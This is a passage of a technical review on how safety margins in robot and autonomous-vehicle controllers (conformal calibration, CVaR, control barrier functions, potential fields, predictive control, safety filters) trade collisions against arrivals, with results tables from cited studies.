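*Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction (2026)* compared a predictor's own uncertainty regions with conformal ones on highway recordings. The predictor's own regions missed their intended coverage, and calibration brought it close to the 95% target. Febbraro and colleagues had a similar result with their robot. A fixed margin calibrated on 50 separate runs averaged 0.213 metres, and errors exceeded it 5.4% of the time, closer to the intended 5% than any other margin they compared.

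Chang and Ahmed (2026), in *Barrier Function Conformal Safety Clearance Certification with CVaR for Driving Trajectory Selection*, calibrated clearance directly, using 300 nuPlan driving sessions from Boston, Pittsburgh and Singapore, half for calibration and half for testing. In each session they selected one path from 15 candidates and compared its forecast clearance over the next four seconds with the clearance the recorded traffic would have left. At 90% coverage the forecast needed a correction of 1.43 metres, so a path with 2 metres of forecast clearance counted as having only 0.57 metres. At 95% the correction was 3.66 metres, and the share of paths with a guaranteed clearance of zero or more fell from 69% to 41%.

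When Chang and Ahmed calibrated each city separately at 90%, the correction was 0.15 metres in Pittsburgh, 0.66 in Boston and 2.70 in Singapore. A few very large errors among the 50 Singapore calibration sessions caused most of the difference. A conformal margin can depend strongly on a handful of cases when the calibration set is small.

Their guarantee covers a path chosen once and compared with a recording. It does not extend to a car that keeps replanning based on its margin, because replanning creates situations that were not in the calibration data.

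Conformal margins can also stop a vehicle from arriving. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) simulated a robot crossing a 10-metre square among pedestrians, with ten runs per setting. One planner updated its conformal margins as errors came in and used them as constraints. When the pattern of errors changed, the margins grew without limit. With eight pedestrians walking towards it, the robot never arrived in time, and its average run lasted 102 seconds. Guo and colleagues' own planner treated the margins as penalties, then checked its plan against them and slowed or braked if the plan failed. It arrived without a collision in 90% of runs and took 39 seconds on average.

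The planner guarantees only that, over a long run, the share of moments with too little clearance stays near the chosen limit. That limit doesn't include moments when the robot loses track of a pedestrian or finds no movement that passes the check.

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *CoSMO*, used conformal prediction for a different uncertainty, about what kind of object the robot was seeing. Their simulated indoor robot had to keep further from some kinds of object than from others, but its vision model often mislabelled them. The robot therefore kept the largest clearance required by any label that the calibration could not rule out. Entering an object's clearance zone counted as a collision and ended the run. The table gives results for 2,195 runs under each rule.

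| Rule for the margin | Collisions | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No margin by object type | 25.5% | 11.3% |
| Margin for the most likely label | 13.1% | 18.4% |
| Conformal margin | 9.8% | 13.8% |
| Largest margin around everything | 8.9% | 8.7% |

Per 100 runs, the conformal margin led to nearly one more collision and five more successes than using the largest margin everywhere. It led to about three fewer collisions and nearly five fewer successes per 100 runs than trusting the most likely label. Under every rule, the robot neither collided nor finished its search in most runs.

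On a real four-legged robot, the calibrated set contained the true label 90.7% of the time, against a target of 90%. The robot still entered a clearance zone in 5 of 30 runs, since identifying an object does not ensure that the robot keeps away from it.

### Averaging the worst outcomes

A chance constraint limits the probability that the vehicle comes too close, but not how much too close it comes. Suppose a planner requires 1 metre of clearance from a cyclist. One path has a 5% chance of bringing the vehicle 0.1 metres too close, and another has a 5% chance of bringing it 1.5 metres too close, which means a crash. Both paths satisfy a constraint that allows a 5% chance of coming within 1 metre.

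Conditional value-at-risk (CVaR) distinguishes the two paths. At α = 0.95, CVaR is the average shortfall in the worst 5% of cases, which is 0.1 metres on the first path and 1.5 metres on the second. If a planner keeps CVaR at zero or below, the chance of a violation is at most 5%, and rare large violations count for more than rare small ones. For Gaussian errors, this requires a margin of 2.06 standard deviations instead of 1.64.

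CVaR is only as reliable as the forecast of the worst cases, so Chang and Ahmed combined it with conformal calibration. They replaced the single forecast with the average clearance in the worst 10% or 30% of sampled futures. The correction then fell from 1.43 to 0.03 metres at 90% coverage and from 3.66 to 0.24 metres at 95%. Most of the caution now came from the forecast, so it could vary with the situation. The planner could guarantee a clearance of zero or more for 87% of paths instead of 69%, and actual coverage stayed above the target.

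### Turning distrust of the forecast into metres

*DR2-MPPI* (Beklaryan, Barseghyan and colleagues, 2026) adds an explicit allowance for a wrong forecast. Its controller extends model predictive path integral control (MPPI), which simulates many slightly different sequences of steering and speed commands and averages them, giving more weight to those with lower penalties. It then carries out the first command and starts again. A sequence's penalty increases if the CVaR of its clearance shortfall is above zero.

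The controller represents the forecast for each obstacle as ten sampled positions. At α = 0.95, the worst 5% of ten samples is half a sample, so the CVaR is the shortfall for the worst sample. Ten samples can easily miss a dangerous possibility, even if the forecast is right.

The researchers therefore assume that the true distribution may lie anywhere within a distance ε of the sampled one. They measure this with the Wasserstein distance, which is the average distance by which probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the worst case, the whole movement falls on the most dangerous 5% of outcomes. An average shift of 0.094 metres is then enough to bring those outcomes 0.094/0.05 = 1.88 metres closer to the vehicle. In general,

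effective clearance = d_s + ε/(1 − α)^(1/p)

Here d_s is the clearance the controller requires anyway, which was zero in these tests. The number p determines how heavily the distance counts large shifts, and all the experiments used p = 1. With p = 2, the same ε would add only 0.42 metres but would describe a smaller set of possible distributions. The correction is the same for every simulated sequence, so it adds almost no computing time.

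The main test was a simulated single-lane roundabout. The vehicle followed a set path among other vehicles, which drove along prerecorded routes and did not react to it. The controlled vehicle updated its forecasts only every 0.4 seconds, so they were often out of date. The researchers ran each controller 100 times. The task cost covers only the runs without a collision and excludes the penalty for risk. It is lower when the vehicle follows its path and speed more closely with less control effort.

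| Controller | Added clearance | Runs with a collision | Mean smallest gap | Task cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain MPPI | None | 100 | −0.16 m | – |
| MPPI with estimated collision probabilities | None | 24 | 0.08 m | 6.07 |
| Earlier MPPI with CVaR | None | 52 | −0.03 m | 6.66 |
| Earlier MPPI with CVaR | 1.88 m | 0 | 1.98 m | 9.95 |
| DR2-MPPI, ε = 0 | None | 67 | −0.05 m | 6.81 |
| DR2-MPPI, ε = 0.094 m | 1.88 m | 0 | 0.77 m | 7.29 |

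A negative gap means that the vehicles overlapped. The added clearance of 1.88 metres cut DR2-MPPI's collisions from 67 to 0 and the earlier controller's from 52 to 0. Without it, DR2-MPPI had more collisions than the earlier controller, so the safety gain came from the clearance and not from the rest of the new design.

The two controllers with a nominal margin of 1.88 metres drove quite differently. The earlier one kept slightly more than the full distance, with an average smallest gap of 1.98 metres and a task cost of 9.95. DR2-MPPI let the smallest gap shrink to 0.77 metres on average and had a task cost of 7.29. It penalises a shortfall without forbidding it, and it weighs the penalty differently from the earlier controller.

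Beklaryan and colleagues found the value 0.094 by trial. They ran 100 simulations at each radius they tested, and collisions generally fell once ε passed about 0.04 (0.8 metres of clearance). They dropped below 5% of runs near 0.08 (1.6 metres). At smaller radii, a slightly larger margin sometimes came with more collisions. Chance could explain part of this, since a rate near 50% typically varies by about five percentage points between sets of 100 runs. A small margin might also delay the vehicle without making it wait for a proper gap, so that it meets the next car instead. The experiment doesn't separate these explanations.

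The simulated vehicles were only 0.8 metres long and 0.3 metres wide, so the clearance was more than twice a vehicle's length and can't be applied directly to cars. The true collision rate could still be as high as about 3%, even with no collisions in 100 runs. The researchers claim no statistical guarantee because they tuned ε by hand instead of calibrating it on measured prediction errors.

The test was repeated with small drones. In simulation, a clearance of 0.03 metres cut the share of runs with a collision from 37 in 100 to 1 in 100. The real drones used 0.17 metres, almost six times as much, because the forecasts ignored effects such as the air that one drone pushes onto another. Three of five real flights without the correction ended in a collision, compared with none of five with it.

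### How far others would have to misbehave

All these methods need an estimate of how wrong a forecast may be. Zanardi, Censi and colleagues instead measure how badly other road users would have to behave for a crash to occur (*A Counterfactual Safety Margin Perspective on the Scoring of Autonomous Vehicles' Riskiness*, 2023). They re-simulate a recorded stretch of driving with one kind of misbehaviour, which they increase step by step. The counterfactual safety margin is the lowest intensity of misbehaviour at which the chance of a collision exceeds a small threshold.

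Suppose a driver behind the autonomous vehicle looks away from the road for half a second and nothing happens, but a crash becomes likely at 0.8 seconds. The margin is then 0.8 seconds of distraction. Besides distraction, Zanardi and colleagues simulated slow reactions, aggressive driving, failure to notice the autonomous vehicle until it was close, and disregard for stop signs and red lights.

A regulator or insurer can estimate the margin in simulation, without access to the vehicle's software. If the simulated vehicle repeats its recorded movements regardless of what others do, the estimate is a lower bound, since a real vehicle would try to avoid the crash. If it responds as well as physically possible, the estimate is an upper bound.

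The researchers tested the measure on simulated episodes. On average, more intense misbehaviour made a collision more likely, although in some individual episodes it avoided a crash. They then impaired a standard simulated driver by delaying its observations by 0.2 seconds or limiting its sight to 10 metres, and its safety margin shrank. The margin did not differ markedly between 100 faster and 100 slower episodes, but the crashes in the faster ones were more severe.

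A margin measured in seconds of distraction can't be compared directly with one measured as the probability of running a red light. Turning either into a crash risk requires knowing how often people behave that way. Zanardi and colleagues propose taking those frequencies from insurance claims and from the misbehaviour that autonomous vehicles record on the road.

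## How does a controller turn a margin into motion?

A controller must convert the calculated margin into steering, throttle and braking many times a second. Most controllers belong to one of three families. Potential and velocity fields push the vehicle away from anything inside its margin. Control barrier functions limit how fast the vehicle may approach the margin's edge. Model predictive control searches for a path that stays outside the margin for the next few seconds. The three behave very differently when the vehicle is already inside its margin or has no way to stay outside it.

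### Attraction and repulsion

In a potential field, the goal pulls the vehicle and every nearby obstacle pushes it. Singletary, Klingebiel and colleagues (2020), in *Comparative Analysis of Control Barrier Functions and Artificial Potential Fields*, describe the original version, which Oussama Khatib published in the 1980s. The pull is proportional to the distance to the goal. The push begins when the gap d to an obstacle falls below a chosen distance d₀, and it grows without limit as the gap closes:

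push = K × (1/d − 1/d₀) / d²

K sets the strength of the push, and d₀ acts as a static margin. The vehicle's velocity is the sum of the pull and all the pushes.

Suppose d₀ is 1 metre, the pull and the push both have strength 1, and an obstacle stands directly between a robot and its goal. When the robot is half a metre from the obstacle and 4 metres from the goal, the pull is 4 and the push is (2 − 1)/0.25 = 4. They cancel, and the robot stops there permanently. Roboticists call this point a local minimum.

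The size of the margin has no simple effect on whether the robot reaches its goal. Singletary and colleagues simulated a robot that had to pass two obstacles without coming within 0.5 metres of either, and they measured d from that limit. The robot reached its goal with d₀ at 1 metre, got stuck at 0.5 metres, reached the goal again at 0.25 metres and began to oscillate at 0.1 metres. Failures were also common in the tests in *Resolving Conflicts Where and When They Arise* (2026), where fixed potential fields solved 55 of 100 navigation problems. They failed where obstacles had hollows that could trap the robot.

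One remedy is to detect that the vehicle is stuck and nudge it sideways. *Real-World Application of Various Trajectory Planning Algorithms on MIT RACECAR* (2021) did this on a small-scale car. The software compared the pull toward the goal with the push from the obstacle, and if the two had trapped the car, it added a vector that steered the car away from the obstacle.

A field always produces a command, even inside the margin, but its push does not guarantee the required clearance. Singletary and colleagues repeated their test with a robot that needed time to change its velocity. With d₀ at 1 or 2 metres, the robot stayed safe but oscillated strongly. With d₀ at 0.5 metres, it stopped oscillating but came closer than the required clearance. If a robot crosses the line from which the formula measures d, d becomes negative and the push in the original formula reverses, pulling the robot further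 in.

### A velocity field for groups of vehicles

MA-DV2F, the controller by Ma and colleagues, computes a separate field for each vehicle and updates it every 0.2 seconds. The field gives a desired heading and a desired speed. The heading is the direction of a sum of arrows. One arrow has length 1 and points towards the target, and each obstacle or vehicle inside the margin adds two more.

The first of these points away from the obstacle. Its length is the shortfall s, the amount by which the gap is smaller than the margin:

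s = (r_c + |v|) − (D − R − r)

Here D is the distance from the vehicle's centre to the obstacle's, R is the obstacle's radius and r is the vehicle's. The first bracket is the margin introduced earlier, which depends on both speeds when two vehicles meet. Each vehicle has a radius of 1.5 metres, so two vehicles start to repel each other at a centre distance of 1.5 + 1.5 + 1.5 = 4.5 metres when both are at rest, and at 9.5 metres when both are moving at the default speed.

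The second arrow breaks standoffs by pointing sideways, at right angles to the line between the vehicle and the obstacle. Its length is D − R. Without it, two vehicles that met head-on could block each other indefinitely. If a vehicle drives at 2.5 metres per second towards an obstacle of radius 2 metres, with its target directly behind the obstacle, repulsion starts at a centre distance of 7.5 metres. At 6 metres the shortfall is 1.5, which outweighs the pull of 1, so with only the pull and the repulsion the vehicle would back away and never get round. The second arrow has length 4 at that distance, so the desired heading is about 97° to the left of the target.

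The sideways arrow always points the same way, so every vehicle moves clockwise around whatever is in front of it. Two vehicles that meet head-on both turn left and pass each other, and a crowd circulates like traffic on a British roundabout. This works because all the vehicles follow the same rule. A car among human drivers could not assume that. The arrow disappears once the obstacle is no longer on the target's side of the vehicle, so vehicles don't keep circling.

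The sideways arrow appears at full length as soon as the vehicle enters the margin, so in the example the desired heading jumps from straight ahead to 80° left. *Motion Planning for Autonomous Ground Vehicles Using Artificial Potential Fields* (2023) points out that classical fields treat the robot as a point, although ground vehicles cannot move in every direction. Ma and colleagues therefore choose the closest heading that the vehicle can reach in the next step. With their steering limit, a vehicle at the default speed can turn about 15° per step, so it needs roughly a second to complete the turn.

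A separate rule sets the speed. If the vehicle is inside the margin by more than a small tolerance and faces the obstacle, it must reverse at the default speed. If it faces away, it must drive forwards. If other vehicles or obstacles block it in front and behind, it stops.

The vehicles take time to carry out these commands because they can speed up or slow down by only about 1 m/s². A vehicle needs roughly 3 metres to stop from the default speed, and its margin against a fixed obstacle is 4 metres. Two vehicles driving at each other need 6 metres between them to stop, and their margin is 6.5 metres. Without the static 1.5 metres, both margins would be too short, which fits the collisions that Ma and colleagues saw when they set r_c to zero.

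### Targets inside a margin

A margin that works well during travel can make the destination unreachable. Suppose two vehicles have parking targets 4 metres apart. Both would fit, with 1 metre between their outlines. But repulsion between vehicles at rest starts at 4.5 metres, so on their targets each would be half a metre inside the other's margin. The repulsion would keep pushing them apart, and neither would settle. A moving vehicle's speed also adds to both margins, so the second vehicle to arrive can push the first off its target.

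The tolerance zones around the targets barely help. If each vehicle stopped at the far edge of its zone, 0.25 metres beyond its target, the two would be 4.5 metres apart, exactly where repulsion begins. If the targets were any closer together, the vehicles could not both stop within tolerance without repulsion acting on them. Ma and colleagues list this as a limitation of their controller. When they generated their scenarios, they kept targets out of the zones around fixed obstacles because a vehicle there would struggle to come to rest.

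The problem is much older than their controller. Ge and Cui (2000), in *New potential functions for mobile robot path planning*, described how an obstacle near the goal can make the goal unreachable for a robot in a potential field. If d₀ is 1 metre and both strengths are 1 in the formula above, and the goal is 0.5 metres from a wall, the pull at the goal is zero but the push is 4, so the robot cannot stay there. It stops where the two balance, about 0.82 metres from the wall and 0.32 metres short of the goal. This run would fail under Ma and colleagues' tolerance of 0.25 metres but succeed under the 0.35 metres that Wei and colleagues allow.

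Ge and Cui solved this by making the repulsion also depend on the robot's distance from the goal, so that the goal becomes the lowest point of the whole field. In effect, the margin shrinks as the robot nears the goal. This is sensible beside a wall or a parked car, but riskier if the nearby object might move.

An ordinary field can also be reliable under some conditions. Paternain, Koditschek and Ribeiro (2016), in *Navigation Functions for Convex Potentials in a Space with Convex Obstacles*, showed that a field around obstacles without hollows can have a single resting place, as close to the goal as the designer likes. This works if the goal is not close to the edge of an obstacle, or if the obstacles are not too flat and the pull towards the goal is about equally strong in every direction.

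### Limits on the speed of approach

A control barrier function does not push the vehicle away. It limits how fast the vehicle may use up its remaining room. Let h be the distance left before the vehicle reaches its limit, for example the gap to an obstacle minus the required margin. The controller may choose any command that satisfies

closing speed ≤ k × h

With k = 1 per second, a vehicle 4 metres from the limit may approach it at up to 4 metres per second, and a vehicle 1 metre away at up to 1 metre per second. The permitted approach speed falls as h shrinks, so the vehicle never crosses the limit as long as it can meet the condition.

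The parameter k determines how early the vehicle brakes. The table shows a vehicle driving straight towards its limit at 2.5 metres per second.

| k (per second) | Slowing starts at | Braking needed at first |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 m | 1.25 m/s² |
| 1 | 2.5 m | 2.5 m/s² |
| 2 | 1.25 m | 5 m/s² |

The vehicle starts slowing at a distance equal to its speed divided by k, so a small k adds a dynamic margin. A large k leaves the vehicle free for longer but requires harder braking. *Closed-Loop Model-Based Control Barrier Functions with Application to Robust Flight Envelope Protection* (2026) notes that in aircraft, a large k can also make the commands more sensitive to small changes in the aircraft's state once the limit takes effect.

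For a car at 20 metres per second that brakes at 4 m/s², k can be at most 0.2. The car must then start slowing 100 metres from its limit, although it could stop in 50. Designers can avoid much of this extra distance by subtracting the braking distance from h. Full braking then always satisfies the condition, and a large k lets the car get close to the 50-metre point before it brakes.

Singletary and colleagues also tested a barrier function on their two-obstacle course. The robot arrived safely and without oscillating at every value of k they tried. The robot that needed time to change its velocity stayed safe at k = 0.5 and k = 1 but not at k = 2, because the controller still assumed that it could change velocity instantly.

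They then flew a small drone that had to keep its centre 0.3 metres from every obstacle. One test was a doorway 0.7 metres wide, leaving its centre a strip 0.1 metres wide. The barrier controller flew the drone through, but the potential field pushed it back and it did not reach the goal. The researchers had tuned only the potential field, so the barrier function had no advantage from tuning. However, one of the researchers, Aaron Ames, had helped introduce control barrier functions, and the tests covered only a few layouts.

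If the vehicle is inside its margin, h is negative and the condition requires it to move away from the obstacle. With k = 1, a vehicle 0.2 metres too close must widen the gap by at least 0.2 metres per second. The condition therefore brings the vehicle back to the edge of the margin gradually, whereas the original potential field could pull it further in.

The condition can also become impossible to meet. *Braking within Barriers* (Gacsi, Kiss and Molnar, 2025) studies a car that brakes with its left and right wheels on surfaces with different grip. Full braking on both sides can spin the car, while equal braking lengthens the stop. The paper's controller keeps the car's rotation and sideways slip within limits, but limits chosen arbitrarily may require more force than the tyres can deliver.

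The solution was to design a backup controller that never exceeds the available force, together with a small set of states in which it can keep the car indefinitely. The main controller may then choose only commands after which the backup could still bring the car into that set within a fixed time without breaking a limit on the way. With suitable settings, such a command always exists. Gacsi and colleagues demonstrated this method in simulation. For robots among moving obstacles, *SC3BF* (2026) instead derives a gain threshold below which the controller always has a solution.

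Keeping the margin does not ensure progress. If the vehicle's desired velocity points straight at an obstacle, the condition reduces that velocity towards zero but adds no sideways motion, so the vehicle stops at the edge of its margin. Wei and colleagues cite unwanted stops like this as a reason to give the controller information about the free space along the planned path.

### Margins in a planned path

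At every step, model predictive control solves an optimisation problem to find the commands that best serve the goal while keeping the vehicle within its physical limits and outside its margins. The margin is therefore a constraint on each point of the planned path. The controller carries out only the first command of each plan and then replans, as the MPPI controllers in the roundabout test do.

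A plain distance constraint has no effect until the planned path reaches the obstacle, which may be too late. Suppose a vehicle plans 1 second ahead and can brake at 1 m/s². At 3 m/s, its plan covers about 3 metres but it needs 4.5 metres to stop, so when the obstacle first enters the plan, the vehicle can no longer avoid it by braking.

Zeng, Zhang and Sreenath (2020), in *Safety-Critical Model Predictive Control with Discrete-Time Control Barrier Function*, added a barrier condition to every step of the plan, which lets the clearance shrink by no more than a fraction γ per step. With a γ of 0.1, the vehicle can use up at most a tenth of its remaining clearance in each step, while a γ of 1 is almost the same as a plain distance constraint.

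They simulated a vehicle that had to get round a circular obstacle of radius 1.5 metres, with steps of 0.2 seconds.

| Constraint | Steps planned ahead | Closest distance to obstacle | Control effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrier, γ = 0.1 | 5 | 1.48 m | 7.6 |
| Barrier, γ = 0.2 | 5 | 0.79 m | 7.5 |
| Barrier, γ = 0.3 | 5 | 0.44 m | 8.3 |
| Barrier, γ = 0.5 | 5 | 0.11 m | 8.8 |
| Distance only | 5 | No solution | – |
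| Distance only | 7 | 0 m | 9.1 |
| Distance only | 30 | 0 m | 8.5 |

With only a distance constraint, the vehicle always went right up to the obstacle's edge, even when it planned 6 seconds ahead. The barrier made it turn earlier and leave a margin whose size depended on γ. Wide berths took less control effort than tight ones because the vehicle could turn gently. But there was only one obstacle and plenty of free space, so these results provide little evidence about narrow streets.

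A small γ can leave the problem without a solution. Take a vehicle 2 metres from its limit that is approaching at 2 metres per second and can brake at 1 m/s². With γ = 0.1, it may use up only 0.2 metres of that distance in the next 0.2 seconds. Even under full braking it would travel 0.38 metres in that time, so no plan satisfies the constraint, although the vehicle could still stop exactly at the limit. Zeng and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between safety and feasibility. They also note that a γ may work now but fail later in the same run, and in 2020 they called choosing γ automatically an open problem.

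When there is no solution, the optimiser returns no valid command, so the vehicle needs a fallback, such as following the rest of its last valid plan or braking. The designer can also avoid the problem by making the margin a soft penalty instead of a hard limit.

Planning further ahead also helps with progress. With γ = 0.4, Zeng and colleagues compared a controller that planned one step ahead with one that planned eight. Only the eight-step controller reached its goal within the time limit, because it started going round the obstacle sooner.

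### Filters that override another planner

A safety filter can also apply any of these limits to a planner that has no safety guarantee of its own, such as a neural network. The filter sits between the planner and the vehicle, checks each command and changes it only if it would break the limit. The usual barrier filter picks the permitted command closest to the planner's.

A planner's command of 3 metres per second at 45° to an obstacle combines 2.1 metres per second towards the obstacle and 2.1 alongside it. If the vehicle is 1.5 metres from its limit and k = 1, the filter cuts the speed towards the obstacle to 1.5 metres per second and leaves the speed alongside it unchanged. If the vehicle is 3 metres from its limit, the filter does nothing. A person can also take the planner's place. In another test by Singletary and colleagues, a pilot tried to fly the drone into obstacles and the filter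 prevented a crash.

Other filters rely on a backup manoeuvre, such as an emergency stop. *Backup-Based Safety Filters* (Kim, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares several such filters. One, model predictive shielding, simulates what would happen if the vehicle followed the planner for one more step and then switched to the backup. If the simulated motion is safe, the planner keeps control. Otherwise, the backup takes over.

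This test can make the filter intervene when there is no danger. For example, a car may have plenty of time to cross a junction before the next vehicle arrives, but an emergency stop in the middle of the junction would be unsafe. The filter evaluates the stop, so it holds the car back. Kim and colleagues identify this reliance on the backup as a key reason such filters are too cautious.

A second filter, gatekeeper, tries many moments for the switch and picks the latest safe one. At a junction, it could find that the car can cross first and stop on the far side. Kim and colleagues prove that whenever model predictive shielding does not override the planner, neither does gatekeeper, and that gatekeeper can also avoid overriding it in other situations. Gatekeeper's check covers a longer period, so a car using it to cross a junction depends on longer forecasts of the other traffic.

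After a filter has taken over, it also needs a rule for handing back control. Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, tested such a rule on cars a tenth of normal size. Twenty times a second, their software computed all the positions the car could reach if it kept to the main controller's command. If any position overlapped an obstacle or another car's forecast path, a simpler safety controller took over. The main controller regained control only after 30 safe control periods, or 1.5 seconds, which prevented rapid switching between the two.

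Musau and colleagues compare the arrangement to a driving instructor who has a second set of controls and lets the student drive as long as the instructor can still step in. Their software represents the reachable positions as boxes that are somewhat too large, so it can raise false alarms. It reduces the false alarms by recomputing the boxes in finer steps for as long as time allows.

The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that a filter needs up-to-date estimates of the vehicle's state with justified error bounds, and a fallback for when its optimisation fails.

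## What happens to collisions and arrivals as the margin grows?

Every controller described so far has a number that sets the size of its margin. The most direct way to learn its effect is to change it and keep everything else the same. Ma and colleagues published the fullest such test in November 2024, using MA-DV2F, their velocity-field controller for groups of simulated vehicles.

### A sweep from no static margin to 3 metres

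Ma and colleagues varied only r_c, the static part of the margin, and kept the dynamic part at one second of travel. Each field held 10 to 50 vehicles and either no obstacles or 25 round ones with radii of 1 to 3 metres. To provoke collisions, they started groups of at least two vehicles around a shared point and placed their targets on its far side, so that their direct routes crossed. The table shows the success rate over 1,000 scenarios per setting. The results for 20 and 40 vehicles follow the same pattern.

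| Vehicles | Obstacles | r_c = 0 | 0.75 m | 1.5 m | 2.25 m | 3 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 85.8% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.9% | 99.6% |
| 30 | 0 | 76.3% | 99.9% | 100% | 99.8% | 98.0% |
| 50 | 0 | 72.4% | 99.8% | 100% | 99.9% | 96.8% |
| 10 | 25 | 53.2% | 83.6% | 99.5% | 95.8% | 66.4% |
| 30 | 25 | 34.3% | 73.4% | 98.4% | 87.1% | 47.5% |
| 50 | 25 | 27.8% | 68.4% | 97.0% | 79.5% | 43.6% |

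Success peaked at a static margin of 1.5 metres in every row. In the most crowded fields, about 14 of the 50 vehicles succeeded with no static margin, 48 or 49 with 1.5 metres and 22 with 3 metres. Each figure in the bottom row covers 50,000 vehicles, so chance explains very little of the differences.

Below 1.5 metres, success fell because the safe rate fell. MA-DV2F ignores everything outside the margin, and without the static part the margin is shorter than a vehicle's braking distance. Ma and colleagues explain that by the time a neighbour enters a fast vehicle's margin, the vehicle may be unable to avoid it.

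On this side of the peak, success depends on obstacles as well as braking distance. With r_c at 0.75 metres, two vehicles driving at each other begin to react 5.75 metres apart, slightly less than the roughly 6 metres they need to stop. Yet without obstacles at least 99.8% of vehicles succeeded, presumably because they had room to turn away. With 25 obstacles, 16% to 32% failed at the same setting, probably because swerving away from another vehicle often led towards an obstacle.

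Above 1.5 metres, success fell because the reach rate fell. A larger margin brings more neighbours into each vehicle's calculation, so the vehicle stays safe but spends more of its time steering away from them and less approaching its target.

The success rate doesn't distinguish collisions from failures to arrive. For 50 vehicles with 25 obstacles, it was 68.4% with a 0.75-metre margin, where the failures were largely collisions, and 79.5% with a 2.25-metre margin, where they were largely vehicles that hadn't arrived.

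### How crowding narrows the range of good settings

Obstacles narrow the range of margins that keep the success rate high. For 50 vehicles without obstacles, every setting from 0.75 to 3 metres kept the rate above 95%. With 25 obstacles, only 1.5 and 2.25 metres did so for 10 vehicles, and only 1.5 metres did for 50 vehicles.

With a static margin of 3 metres, fixed obstacles lowered the success rate far more than other vehicles did. Going from 10 to 50 vehicles on an open field lowered it by less than 3 percentage points, but adding 25 obstacles to a field of 10 vehicles lowered it by 33. A vehicle that blocks the way soon moves on, while an obstacle stays there for the whole run.

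Many gaps between obstacles that are open at the default r_c close at the largest one. For example, a vehicle could physically fit between two obstacles with a radius of 2 metres if their centres were 7 metres apart. To pass at the default speed without entering either margin, it needs the centres to be 15 metres apart when r_c is 1.5 metres, and 18 metres apart when r_c is 3 metres.

A larger margin can also cover a vehicle's target. An obstacle of this size repels a parked vehicle within 5 metres of its centre when r_c is 1.5 metres, the default, and within 6.5 metres when r_c is 3 metres. Ma and colleagues kept targets out of the obstacles' zones, but if they used the same scenarios for every margin, some targets that were free at 1.5 metres would have been inside a zone at 3 metres. Part of the steep fall would then come from blocked targets rather than blocked routes.

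Tests on other robots gave similar results. Wang and colleagues simulated an indoor robot that keeps different distances from different kinds of object, with 200 runs in each of two homes. In both, they replaced the margin for the most likely label with their more cautious conformal margin. In the more open home, collisions fell from 25 to 15 and successes from 29 to 28. In the more cramped one, collisions fell from 52 to 46 and successes from 49 to 40. The robot lost one success for every ten collisions prevented in the open home, and three for every two in the cramped one. Two homes are a small sample, but Wang and colleagues plausibly attribute the difference to the open layout, which left other routes around the enlarged obstacles.

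Boldrer, Kamler and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Aware Multi-UAV Implicit Coordination in the Wild*, simulated ten drones that started on a circle and crossed it at the same time. In the version with obstacles, they varied the size of the drones but not the margin. A drone with a radius of 1 metre needs as much space between obstacles as one with a radius of 0.2 metres and an extra margin of 0.8 metres. The larger size raised the crossing time from 22 to 28 seconds in open air, and from 24 to 44 seconds among obstacles. Among the obstacles, a drone placed at random could fly in a straight line for an average of 6.6 metres before hitting something if it was small, and 2.2 metres if it was large.

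### Limits of the sweep

The exact position of Ma and colleagues' peak is uncertain. Apart from 1.5 metres, which they had already chosen as the controller's default, they tested no values between 0.75 and 2.25 metres, so the best value could lie anywhere in that range. They also did not vary the dynamic part of the margin. A controller with a longer or shorter dynamic part would presumably need a different static part, since the two add up to the distance in which a vehicle has to react.

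All the vehicles were simulated and followed the same rules. Ma and colleagues expect that if some vehicles behaved unexpectedly, the margin would have to grow and fewer vehicles would arrive. The best margin for ordinary traffic could therefore be larger than the best margin for cooperating vehicles, and the success rate at that margin could be lower.

### Why comparing controllers is not enough

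Differences between controllers can resemble the same trade-off, but they aren't necessarily evidence of it. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, the older neural network's vehicles arrived but often collided. Its success rate was 72.9% for 10 vehicles without obstacles, 20.4% for 20 and 0.5% for 50. CL-MAPF, the search-based planner, had the opposite problem and left the harder vehicles standing.

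The two resemble MA-DV2F with too small and too large a margin, respectively, but CL-MAPF's failures came from its path search. Ma and colleagues had to cut its searches short, and with 50 vehicles it still took over six minutes per scenario on average. Its success rate also rose from 42.9% with 10 vehicles to 59.9% with 50, and it was higher with obstacles than without. An excessive margin would have lowered the success rate as vehicles or obstacles were added, so shrinking CL-MAPF's margin would probably not have helped much.

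Controllers that keep similar distances from obstacles can reach the goal at very different rates. *DualShield* (2026) compares four controllers in simulation, each of which had to bring a car into a target lane and keep it there. Three of them never collided. Their closest distances to other vehicles and obstacles were 0.24, 0.26 and 0.28 metres, and their success rates were 80%, 100% and 0%. The fourth came within 0.16 metres, succeeded in 90% of runs and collided in the other 10%.

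A car can also stop making progress for reasons unrelated to its safety margin. *Dash2Sim* (2026) rebuilds road work zones in simulation from dashcam videos. In these scenes, the rule-based planner PDM-Closed had far fewer collisions than the other planners but struggled to advance. The paper links the poor progress to the planner's inability to change lanes, which a smaller margin would not fix.

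A driving system that is cautious on average can still crash. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (2026) tested Autoware.Universe, an open-source driving system, as it merged into a roundabout where another vehicle was already circulating. It crashed in 8 of 120 runs. The assessment rated 103 of the 112 collision-free runs as conservative or ultra-conservative, based on their time to collision. In the runs that ended in a crash, the other vehicle started between 1.2 and 1.4 seconds from collision, closer than in any successful run. The system left more room than necessary when it had plenty of time and too little when it had almost none, so scaling its whole margin up or down would improve one behaviour and worsen the other.

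### Smaller sweeps on other robots

The remaining sweeps cover narrower ranges, and not all of them have a peak. Wang and colleagues tested how much misjudged clearances affect their simulated indoor robot. The robot normally had to keep a minimum distance from five common kinds of object, ranging from 0.2 metres for a television to 0.5 metres for a table. They made it plan with distances 0.1 metres smaller or larger but still used the original distances to count collisions.

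| Planning distance | Success rate | Collisions | Stuck |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 m smaller | 13.3% | 11.2% | 40.9% |
| As specified | 12.7% | 10.3% | 43.6% |
| 0.1 m larger | 11.5% | 10.0% | 47.3% |

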